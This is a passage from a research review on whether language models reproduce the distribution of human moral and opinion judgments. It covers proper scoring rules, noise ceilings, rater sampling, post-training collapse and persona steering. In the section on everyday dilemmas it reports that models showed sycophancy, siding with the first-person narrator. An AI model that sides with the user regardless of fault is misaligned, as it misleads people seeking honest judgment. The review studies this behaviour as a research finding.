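| 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With five raters, saying 0.8 has only a small advantage (0.167 against 0.173), and with three raters the best report is slightly below the truth. The problem is worse for rare answers. If 10 percent of people would keep quiet, five raters include none of them 59 percent of the time, so a model scores best by giving "keep quiet" no probability. Adding scenarios of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain, because the bias is in the expected score.

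A *proper scoring rule* avoids this. Under such a rule, no report has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and under a *strictly proper* one, every other report has a worse score. Squared error is strictly proper. If p is the population share, q is the model's probability and n people answer, then

expected squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term comes from sampling and is the same for every model, so it can't give an overconfident model an advantage. With one rater and a true share of 0.7, a model that predicts 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while an overconfident model that predicts 1.0 has an expected squared error of 0.30.

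The log score, which penalises a model by −log₂ of the probability it gave to each person's answer, is also strictly proper. The truthful model's expected penalty is 0.88 bits, while the overconfident model's is infinite. Cross-entropy is the average of this penalty, so Learning with Disagreements lost the safeguard of a strictly proper score when it replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distances. That safeguard mattered because some of the task's items had only four ratings.

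Baan and colleagues call their distribution error, the total variation distance, a proper scoring rule. This is true if the population's shares are known, because the distance is then 0 only for the true shares, but not if the shares come from a few votes. Their own results still hold because they had 100 votes per item. With two options and that many votes, the report with the best expected score is always within one percentage point of the truth.

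The same bias is well known for Wasserstein distance. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that, with two outcomes, the prediction with the lowest expected distance from a sample generally differs from the true distribution. For any sample size, there is a case where the outcome is uncertain but a prediction of complete certainty has the lowest expected distance. Wasserstein distance equals total variation when there are two outcomes, so the proof also applies to total variation.

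Bellemare and colleagues were concerned with training models, but the arithmetic also applies to scoring them. Their remedy for ordered scales is the *Cramér distance*, which squares the differences between the running totals instead of taking their absolute values:

C(P, Q) = Σ (F_P(k) − F_Q(k))²

With the Cramér distance, as with squared error, sampling adds the same expected amount to every model's score. In one test, networks were trained to predict the year of a song from features of the recording. The network trained with the Cramér distance had a lower Wasserstein distance on new songs than the one trained with the Wasserstein distance itself.

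Researchers can still report absolute distances, which are easier to interpret. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports Manhattan distance alongside squared error. If the two measures rank models differently and there are few raters, squared error is safer to rely on.

### Noise ceilings

A *noise ceiling* is the best score that any predictor could expect, given how many people answered. For distances, where lower is better, it is a floor. Without one, a reader can't tell how much of a model's error comes from the model and how much comes from the limited number of human answers.

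Baan and colleagues built two stand-ins for a very good classifier by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item. The stand-ins' errors were spread across items almost identically, with a total variation distance of 0.02 between the two distributions. RoBERTa's error distribution was 0.50 from that of the first stand-in, and adjusting RoBERTa's temperature only reduced this to 0.45. Sampling error therefore explains little of RoBERTa's poor performance.

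But a forecaster could do better than these stand-ins, because twenty votes give only a noisy estimate of the population's shares. One that knew those shares would come about twice as close to the 100 votes as the twenty votes do.

Lourie and colleagues estimated the limit for *Scruples*, their collection of forum stories, without gathering more votes. They imagined an oracle that knows what share of the community would give each verdict on a story, but not which people happened to vote. To estimate its score, they

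1. fitted a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the shares vary from story to story, to the votes on all the stories;
2. combined it with each story's own votes to get a range of plausible true shares, which is wide for a story with eight votes and narrow for one with thousands;
3. calculated the oracle's expected score over that range.

In simulations with only three votes per item, the estimates were within about 1 percent of the oracle's actual accuracy and cross-entropy.

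On the real stories, the oracle's estimated cross-entropy was 0.742 and the best model's was 1.030. Always guessing the overall frequencies of the five verdicts would score roughly 1.13, so the model achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over that guess. Lourie and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two briefly described actions was less ethical. On this task, the oracle's estimated score was 0.498, the best model's was 0.566 and a 50–50 guess would score 0.693, so the model achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. This supports the researchers' view that the long stories were hard for models mainly because they were complex.

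The method assumes that people vote independently. Partly for this reason, Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, but forum users can still read other verdicts before giving their own. If they tend to agree with the verdicts they read, the votes on a story will be more alike than independent votes, and the estimated limit will be too optimistic.

Dillion and colleagues used a simpler check for average ratings. They split their participants into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves' average ratings of each moral scenario. The typical gap was 0.23 points on the scale from −4 to 4. The gaps were significantly greater than zero in every split, although both halves came from the same sample. A statistically significant gap between a model and the human average therefore doesn't show a meaningful difference.

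The size of the gap between the two halves' averages is more informative. Both averages contain sampling error, and each comes from only half of the participants. The full sample's average should therefore be only about half as far from the population's average as the two halves' averages are from each other. That is roughly 0.12 points, or about 0.02 when squared. GPT-5's mean squared error on these scenarios was 1.00 and Qwen-3-32B's was 0.57, so sampling error explains very little of either model's error.

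Subtracting the noise floor from a model's absolute distance is a mistake. If a model is 30 points off and the sample is off by about 4 points in a random direction, the sampling error reduces the measured distance as often as it increases it, so the expected distance stays close to 30. Subtraction works with squared error. If p̂ is the observed share among n people, with n at least 2, subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) removes the sampling term on average.

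### Who answers

Adding raters reduces random error, but it can't make a sample represent people it leaves out. The judgments in *Scruples* all come from people who chose to comment on one English-language forum, so they can show how opinion divides in that community but not among the public.

Paid online workers are easier to select, but selection can bias the sample. Lourie and colleagues screened their crowd workers with software that rates people's reliability by how well they agree with others. This screening removes careless workers, but it may also remove some who hold unusual views.

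Dillion and colleagues recruited their US sample through an online platform. The sample matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, but it could still differ in other ways, such as religion or interest in online surveys. Their second dataset, the international survey on family and gender roles, had stricter sampling rules, which required *probability samples* (people selected at random from the population) of at least 1,000 per country.

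Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced sample by *weighting*, which counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Shankar and colleagues used the weights supplied with their Asian survey data. Suppose half of a population is under 40, but 80 of the 100 people who answer the expenses case are under 40. If 70 percent of the younger people and 40 percent of the older ones choose "report", the raw share is 64 percent. Weighting the two groups equally gives 55 percent.

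The correction has a cost, because the result now depends heavily on 20 older people. The *effective sample size* measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of person i. Each younger person has a weight of 0.625 and each older person 2.5, so the effective sample size is 64, not 100.

Weighting matters little if the groups give similar answers or the sample is already balanced. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), reweighting the sample to match the population changed one model's Jensen–Shannon divergence only from 0.0108 to 0.0109. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded.

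### Why narrow groups are harder to measure

A large survey can still contain very few people from some groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports that one wave of a major US opinion panel has roughly thirty Black Republicans. With thirty people and a 60–40 split, even a perfect model has an expected distance of about 0.07 from the sampled answers.

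That is as large as many real differences between groups. In the same surveys, the average distance between a group's answers and the public's was 0.039 for groups defined by gender, 0.071 for party, 0.080 for race and 0.088 for religion. Sampling error can therefore make a small group look more distinctive than it is, and make a model look worse than it is at predicting the group's answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that this noise produces spurious findings unless researchers correct for it. After the correction, the squared distance from the public was still 2.5 times as large for groups defined by three traits as for groups defined by one.

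Researchers can make estimates for a small group more stable by combining its data with data from similar groups, but the estimates then depend partly on how similar the researchers assume the groups to be. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) accepts this method if the study states its assumptions.

### What a study should report

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard. A study should state whose answers it uses, how it sampled those people and collected their answers, how it obtained the model's answers, and which measure it uses to test its claim. Subgroup results should include the number of people in each group and a margin of uncertainty. If the data are weighted, it is worth checking whether the conclusions hold under other reasonable weights.

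For a scenario test, the number of people per scenario is more useful than the total number of answers. A study should report the median and minimum number of people per scenario, and whether the same people answered many scenarios. If they did, the study should estimate the margin of uncertainty by resampling both people and scenarios.

Researchers should report the model's score next to the score that a perfect model would get on average with the same number of raters. They can estimate the perfect model's score by treating the observed share of each answer as the true share, simulating new samples of the same size, and averaging the samples' distances from the observed shares. With very few raters, this estimate is too low because small samples understate disagreement.

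It also helps to publish the individual answers with an anonymous code for each rater, so that others can check how much a result depends on a few people. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often leave these codes out.

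## How closely do models match the spread of human answers, and why do they fall short?

Models come close to the spread of human answers when nearly everyone agrees, but are often far off when people are divided. This is partly because a model that always gives the most popular answer is bound to be further from a close vote than from a lopsided one. Post-training also contributes by teaching models to favour one answer over the others.

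The gap also depends on the task. Most studies of moral scenarios record a model's own verdicts, while SimBench asks models to predict people's answers.

### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

The Moral Dilemma Dataset is the most direct test on everyday scenarios. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, written between July and December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the verdicts that the narrator is or is not in the wrong, which account for 98.6 percent of replies. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each post as a neutral retelling so that models would not recognise the forum. It also checked each retelling three times for remaining resemblance to a forum post, and the team kept only the 7.2 percent that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. In one dilemma, the narrator can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but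 has two children to think of, and asks whether it is okay to refuse.

Ten models released in 2024 and early 2025 judged whether the narrator's behaviour in each dilemma was acceptable. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. Each was prompted to act as "an impartial moral evaluator", so the answers are the model's own verdicts rather than predictions of how people would answer.

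The paper's text gives an average gap between the human and model shares of 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. In its detailed results, the gap is slightly higher for the three Claude models, at 0.29 to 0.33, and is 0.31 to 0.34 for the other four models. A panel that pooled all ten models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. On the dilemmas closest to an even split, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel.

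It would be easy to conclude from this rise that models understand contested dilemmas less well. But a model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of one minus the majority share, so its gap would rise even more steeply. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of agreement, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, the models compare with two trivial strategies as follows:

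| | Most contested fifth | Other four fifths | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Panel of ten models | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Always the majority verdict | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always 50–50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The GPT models did no better overall than either trivial strategy, although one of these, always giving the majority verdict, requires knowing what the majority thinks. The models beat that strategy on the most contested dilemmas, so their verdicts must have varied between runs at least some of the time. They did slightly worse than it on the rest, so they sometimes took the unpopular side even when people leaned clearly one way.

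Sampling error doesn't explain the gap on contested dilemmas. With about 32 human judgments and 32 model runs, a model with exactly the right probabilities would still be off by about 0.10 on a close vote, but the GPT models were off by more than three times as much.

The filter is a bigger concern. A retelling is kept only if GPT-4o-mini doesn't recognise the forum's style in it, so the most typical forum disputes are probably underrepresented. The voters also read the original posts, while the models read the retellings. Russo and colleagues compared the two versions with 100 people, half of whom read originals and half retellings. On basic facts, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute, 86 to 92 percent of those who read retellings gave the most common answer among those who read originals. That is reassuring, but these questions would not detect a change of tone or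 a lost detail that affected how much people blamed the narrator.

The forum's users are also a narrow sample. They write in English, are comfortable discussing private conflicts in public, and probably reflect mostly Western norms.

### Siding with the narrator

The retelling also removed a second source of error. On the original posts, models matched the forum well when more than 90 percent of commenters supported the narrator, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12. When more than 90 percent opposed the narrator, the divergence was over 0.35. Russo and colleagues attribute this gap to *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to side with the person it is talking to. After the retelling, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

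People who ask a chatbot for advice usually tell the story in the first person. The gaps of 0.22 to 0.34 may therefore understate how far a chatbot's verdicts are from what other people would say, at least when the user is at fault.

### A narrower range of values

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used a language model to extract the moral values mentioned in each explanation, then grouped the resulting 3,783 different expressions into 60 values with the help of software and five human reviewers.

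People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care and respect. But the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values that models most underused.

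The difference was largest on ambiguous dilemmas, so a narrow set of values could be one reason models' verdicts vary too little. The same team's steering method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, builds on this idea by giving models samples of the values people cite. However, some of the difference could be stylistic, because the prompt asked models for a concise explanation in a fixed format, while forum users wrote whatever they liked.

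### The same leanings as people, but stronger

The Moral Machine experiment collected about 40 million answers to its self-driving car dilemmas. The two groups of possible victims in each dilemma differ in features such as age, number and species. Researchers measure how much each feature matters by calculating its *average marginal component effect*, which is the difference in the probability of being spared between characters who have the feature and those who don't, averaged over everything else that varies.

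One group is always spared, so the two shares add up to 100 percent and the effect is the difference between them. An effect of 0.6 for species means that, in choices between people and pets, people are spared 80 percent of the time and pets 20 percent.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models from 2023 on up to 50,000 such dilemmas. Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people on several features.

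bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the test to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. These are some of the results for versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 to January 2024, converted into shares:

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare humans over pets | 80% | over 95% |
| Spare those obeying the law | 65% | 80% |
| Spare pedestrians over passengers | 55% | 75% |
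| Spare fit people over unfit people | 60% | 45% |

A score based on the majority answer would count the first three rows as full agreement. But on pedestrians and passengers, people are split about as evenly as in the expenses case, and GPT-4 differs from them by 20 points. The last row is the only one where the model and most people favor opposite answers.

Some mismatches have simpler causes. PaLM 2, a Google model, tended slightly to spare the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it why, it often answered that fewer people would die, which was false. This looks more like a reading error than an unusual moral view.

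Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 trolley dilemmas into 107 languages and tested 19 models from 2024 or earlier. They expressed each model's preferences on six features as shares and measured their distance from people's shares as the square root of the sum of squared differences, which can range from 0 to 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B was closest to people. GPT-4o mini was furthest away because its preferences were close to all-or-nothing on most features; for example, it spared humans over pets every time.

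Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6. Even on a scale that runs to 2.45, 0.6 is a large score, because a coin flip would score at most 0.73 if people's preferences on the six features are no stronger than their 80–20 preference for humans over pets. Several of the models may therefore have matched human answers no better than a coin flip would.

Jin and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so a 70 percent share means that a model chose one side in 70 percent of different dilemmas, not in 70 percent of repeated runs. A model could therefore match people's average leanings perfectly while giving the same answer every time to any single dilemma. Newer models often refused to answer, so the researchers started their answers with the words "it should save". In four open models, suppressing refusals more thoroughly brought the answers closer to people's, which suggests that safety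 training contributes to the mismatch.

### Do newer models vary more?

Tests from April 2026 suggest that newer models' own verdicts are still very stable. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 100 moral scenarios three times with extra reasoning and three times without. In every setting, the yes-or-no verdict varied between the three runs on at most seven scenarios.

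Madur collected no human answers, but simple probability gives a rough idea of how often the models would disagree if they varied as people do. Three people chosen at random will disagree 74 percent of the time about a scenario that splits people 55–45. They would disagree on only seven scenarios in 100 if about 98 percent of people agreed on each one. Agreement that high is hard to believe for a set that includes 15 trolley problems, along with scenarios about gene editing and encryption backdoors.

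This comparison is fair only to the Claude and GPT models, which ran at their default temperatures. Madur ran the other three at temperature 0, where nearly identical answers are expected.

### How well can models forecast people's answers?

A model with fixed opinions could still predict how people's answers divide. Hu and colleagues tested this with SimBench, which scores a uniform guess at 0 and a perfect match at 100.

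Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, and most models scored below 20. These scores average two sets of questions, one about whole populations and one about narrower groups, such as an age band. Models were somewhat less accurate on the narrower groups.

Results varied a lot by subject. For whole populations, the five top-scoring models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes. They did worse when people had to choose what to do, either by picking between gambles or by deciding Moral Machine dilemmas. So a good score on opinion surveys is weak evidence that a model can forecast answers to a scenario test.

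The models often did worse than a uniform guess on three other subjects: manipulative personality traits, belief in conspiracy theories, and how funny people find jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for models to simulate people with socially undesirable views. This is plausible for the first two subjects but explains less about the jokes, because taste in humor may be hard to predict.

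Larger models generally did better. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. If this pattern has continued, current models should score well above 40.8, since they are far more capable than any model in the study.

Opinion surveys provide some evidence of this. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared the percentages models wrote with people's answers from 66 countries. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the closest, with an average alignment score of 0.862. This score is not comparable with a SimBench score. It is also less impressive than it looks, because even a uniform guess always scores at least 0.5 on this measure.

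### Where post-training helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They grouped the questions by the entropy of people's answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. Post-training raised the average score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which base models forecast better.

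For a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a vote of about 76–24. The expenses case has an entropy of 0.99, well within the range where post-training hurts.

The correlation is very high partly because it is based on averages over many questions. Individual questions must vary much more. There are also two reasons not to read the crossover point too literally.

Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages. Written percentages suit post-trained models better, but the comparison then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the method. If they had used token probabilities for both kinds of model, post-training would probably have looked worse, and the crossover would probably have come at a lower entropy.

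The second reason is that a model can score well on divided questions by spreading its answers roughly evenly across the options, even if it has learned nothing about people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers tend to be spread this way. The base models' advantage on these questions therefore shows that their answers are less concentrated, but not that they can predict which questions divide people.

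Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects of post-training statistically. They estimate that post-training directly raised scores by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by making the answers more concentrated. Some of the direct gain could come from the switch to written percentages.

Training models on human choices avoids the narrowing. The Centaur models are Llama models trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. The 70-billion-parameter Centaur improved on its base model while keeping that model's broad spread of answers on divided questions. But it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version of the same base model. The ordinary version gained more from questions on which people agree.

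### Why training on preferences concentrates answers

In the simplest form of post-training, the model learns to copy one example answer to each question. A model that learned this perfectly would give that answer a probability of 1. If the trainer picked "report" because 55 percent of raters preferred it, the training data does not record that the other 45 percent did not.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* keeps more information, but it can end up in nearly the same place. It first trains a reward model to predict which of two answers raters prefer. It then adjusts the language model to maximise

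average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model‖base model)

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the base model, and a larger β makes that penalty weaker. The best solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose the base model gives "report" and "keep quiet" equal probability, and 55 percent of raters prefer "report". A standard reward model sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The trained model's odds in favour of "report" are then (55/45)^β:

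| β | Probability of "report" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.98 |

The model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1. At higher values, a slight majority among raters turns into near-certainty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used a β of 100 in some of their runs. If the rewards were on the same scale as in this example, the model would answer "keep quiet" about once in 500 million times.

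Hu and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, based on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for leaving out any text that people write. Reward training mainly penalises it for producing text that is unlikely under its target, so it can settle on one good answer and leave out others with little penalty. This difference matters when a model can't match its target exactly. But in the example above, the model's answers are concentrated even though it matches its target perfectly. The main problem is that the target exaggerates small differences in reward.

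### Default collapse

Dierking and colleagues tested this process directly in October 2026. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individual choice or loyalty to the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to prefer one side, then tested them on questions left out of the training.

When trained on model answers, the models came to choose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. This happened for both sides of all six values, even when the model had originally leaned the other way. It also happened on work and family questions, which the training data did not include, and in answers in the models' own words. The team calls this *default collapse*. Training on preferences had the same effect, and the models also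 became harder to steer to the other side on request.

The experiment shows that one-sided training is enough to cause the collapse, but not how much such training contributes to the narrowing in commercial models, because companies train on many goals at once and their data is rarely so one-sided.

The team tried two remedies. The first was to train the collapsed Llama models to recognise which option fits a stated principle. The models went from near zero to over 90 percent both at this task and at taking the other side on request. But their default answers stayed one-sided, so this remedy would do little to bring those answers closer to the human distribution.

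The second remedy, *stance-distribution matching*, deals with the default itself. The developer chooses a target share for each perspective, and training adds a penalty for straying from it. In theory, the best solution is a compromise between the target and the result of ordinary reward training:

share ∝ (share from reward training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. If reward training alone would give a 98–2 split and the target is 55–45, an α of 0.5 gives 89–11 and an α of 0.9 gives 64–36. A weak penalty therefore fails to prevent most of the collapse.

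In two small runs, the method moved the models' answers closer to the target, reducing the divergence from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. However, the models still learned to favour one side of a second value that the penalty didn't protect. The same language model rated the answers during training and in the final test, so a different judge might find a smaller improvement.

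This does not yet match human disagreement on each scenario. The developers chose the targets themselves instead of taking them from human answers, and they applied each target to all the relevant questions together. A model could meet a 50–50 target by always choosing the individualist option on half of the questions and the group option on the other half. Its gap from the human answers would still be 50 points on every question where people split evenly.

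### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues tested whether models predict human disagreement better when they reason through both sides before answering. They asked models of five sizes what share of people would apply a label such as "hate speech" to a text or prefer one chatbot reply to another. They compared ordinary post-trained models with *reasoning-trained* models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in January 2025. The reasoning-trained models had learned to write long chains of reasoning through training that rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

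On the items that divided people most, the reasoning-trained models did better in only 18 percent of matched comparisons. But ordinary models did better in 70 percent of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

The averages give a milder picture of the reasoning-trained models. These are the average gaps on the most divisive items when the prompt contained no worked examples:

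| | Ordinary, immediate answer | Ordinary, step by step | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning-trained models came second on four of the five tasks. All of these averages are still worse than a constant guess of 50–50.

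To find out why, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, the reasoning-trained model focused on the labelling instructions and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The ordinary model focused more on differences in people's backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage the focus on instructions, but 40 items are too few to establish this.

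Extra reasoning made little difference on SimBench either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length before answering, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort.

Reasoning may also make different models' verdicts more alike. In Madur's test, it changed the verdict on only 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. But on the 21 scenarios where the five models had disagreed, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This result is tentative because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. If the effect is real, pooling the verdicts of several reasoning models would recover less of the human spread than the panel of older models did on the forum dilemmas.

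## Can a model be steered toward the answers of a particular group?

A model can match a whole population's answers and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose a company employs equal numbers of managers and junior staff. In the expenses case, 80 percent of the managers would report the friend but only 20 percent of the junior staff would, so the company splits 50–50. A model that predicts 20 percent for the managers and 80 percent for the junior staff also gets a 50–50 total, but it has the two groups reversed and is off by 60 percentage points for each.

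*Steering* a model means changing its prompt, its training or its output so that its answers match those of a stated group. Some methods need only the group's name, while others need thousands of real answers. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, which usually record respondents' age, religion and politics.

### Naming the group in the prompt

In *persona prompting*, the prompt describes a member of the group, then asks the question and lists the options. The researcher then measures the model's distribution of answers by one of the usual methods. The prompt contains no human answers, so the model has to rely on whatever it learned about the group in training.

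The wording of the description makes some difference. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of persona prompt on five open models, using 100 US poll questions and eight groups defined by race and gender. Some prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some asked the model to think of such a person, and some staged a short interview in which the person stated their race and gender. When prompts stated race and gender outright, OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate of the five models, had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.12 with the interview format and 0.14 with the other two. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

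Two of the largest models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than random answers. Lutz and colleagues read the distributions from token probabilities, and in 88 percent of cases Llama gave a single option a probability above 0.999. Llama was good at picking the most popular answer but seems to have been unable to express how people's opinions divide.

None of this shows that the group label itself helps. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared prompts with and without a label on 92 questions from three surveys. They scored both against the group's answers, using the alignment score based on Wasserstein distance, where 100 is a perfect match. For the five main models, adding the label raised the average score from 80.1 to 81.1 when the models wrote out percentages. When the models gave single answers over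 repeated runs, the average stayed at 64.0. Some combinations of model and survey improved and others got worse.

Labels did no better on everyday moral dilemmas. Russo and colleagues gave each run a persona to imitate the forum users behind the Moral Dilemma Dataset. The average gap from the human share was 0.29 when they took the persona's age and gender from what users had disclosed, and 0.27 when they inferred age, gender and politics from users' posting histories. GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 0.25 with no persona.

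### How much accuracy models lose on specific groups

SimBench measures how much harder it is to predict a group than a whole population. Hu and colleagues asked five leading models about the same survey questions twice, once for everyone and once for people who shared a single trait. These are the average changes in the SimBench score, on which a uniform guess gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100:

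| Trait named in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Gender | −1.2 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious practice | −9.9 |

Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so they regard these losses as a likely upper bound. But steering only matters where groups differ, and a model that can't adjust on those questions is of little use for studying groups. The losses don't show whether the models barely reacted to the group label or exaggerated how distinctive the groups are, since either error would lead to poor results on distinctive groups.

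Matching individual people's answers is a stricter test than matching the share of a group that gives each answer. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the demographic profiles of 16,000 real participants in the international survey on family and gender roles and had it predict each person's answers to 36 questions. They then compared 547,419 of these predictions with the participants' actual answers.

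Even the best possible model would make many mistakes on such a test if it saw only a demographic profile, because two women of the same age in the same country often disagree about family life.

### Showing the model real answers

A prompt can also include examples of how the group answered other questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested this. For each new question, software picked the five most similar questions from a large collection of polls, and the prompt gave the group's real percentages for each. The model then had to write its prediction in the same format.

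The examples barely helped, and on one of the two test sets they made all four models slightly worse. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the required format may be part of the reason. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

Their main method was *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The training data, called SubPOP, pairs 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center polls with the answers of 22 groups in the US population. Each training step works as follows:

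1. The prompt names a group, such as people living in the South, and asks a poll question with lettered options.
2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. Software calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of these probabilities from the group's real shares, with people first.
4. The training adjusts the model slightly to reduce the divergence.

If a group splits 55–45 on a question and the model gives probabilities of 90% and 10% to the same two answers, this training raises the 10% toward 45%. Ordinary post-training, which uses one preferred answer per question, would lower it.

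Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from polls left out of the training. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from each group's answers:

| | Group label only | Label and five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.166 | 0.094 |

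A uniform guess had a distance of 0.178, so the smaller Llama models had learned almost nothing useful from the label alone. Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 40 percent in this table, though the paper's summary gives 46 percent as the top of the range. The remaining distance is about three times the 0.031 that comes from sampling people. Results were similar on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

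The same study shows that a method can improve majority agreement and still do badly on the full distribution. *Modular pluralism* trains several models on texts from different communities and has another model combine their outputs. It cut the error rate in identifying a group's most common answer from 72.7 to 55.6 percent, but its distance from the group's full distribution was 0.285, much worse than a uniform guess.

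### Does the fine-tuned model follow the label?

Fine-tuning could reduce the distance for every group simply by teaching the model more about American opinion in general. To test whether the group named in the prompt affects the model's predictions, Suh and colleagues compared one group's real answers with the predictions for a different group. If it does, the answers of people who never finished high school should be closer to the predictions for high school graduates than to those for postgraduates.

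Unlike the original model, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B showed this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data included only two education groups. This kind of test would also reveal the error in the model that swapped managers and junior staff, because its predictions for one group would match the other group's answers.

Even so, much of the improvement is probably general. Fine-tuning closed 46.7 percent of the gap between prompting and the sampling floor for the 22 groups in the training data, and 44.7 percent for age groups, none of which were in the training data. If most of the gain came from knowledge of particular groups, we would expect a bigger difference.

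More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set already gave 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that, if the current trend continues, Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07.

### Does the training carry over to new questions?

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how far this kind of training generalises, using the overall answers of poll respondents instead of those of separate groups. Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on 70 percent of the 1,506 questions in a collection of Pew polls. The trained model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on the questions left out of training, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. The distance on the training questions was nearly the same, at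 0.12, so the model had not just memorised the answers.

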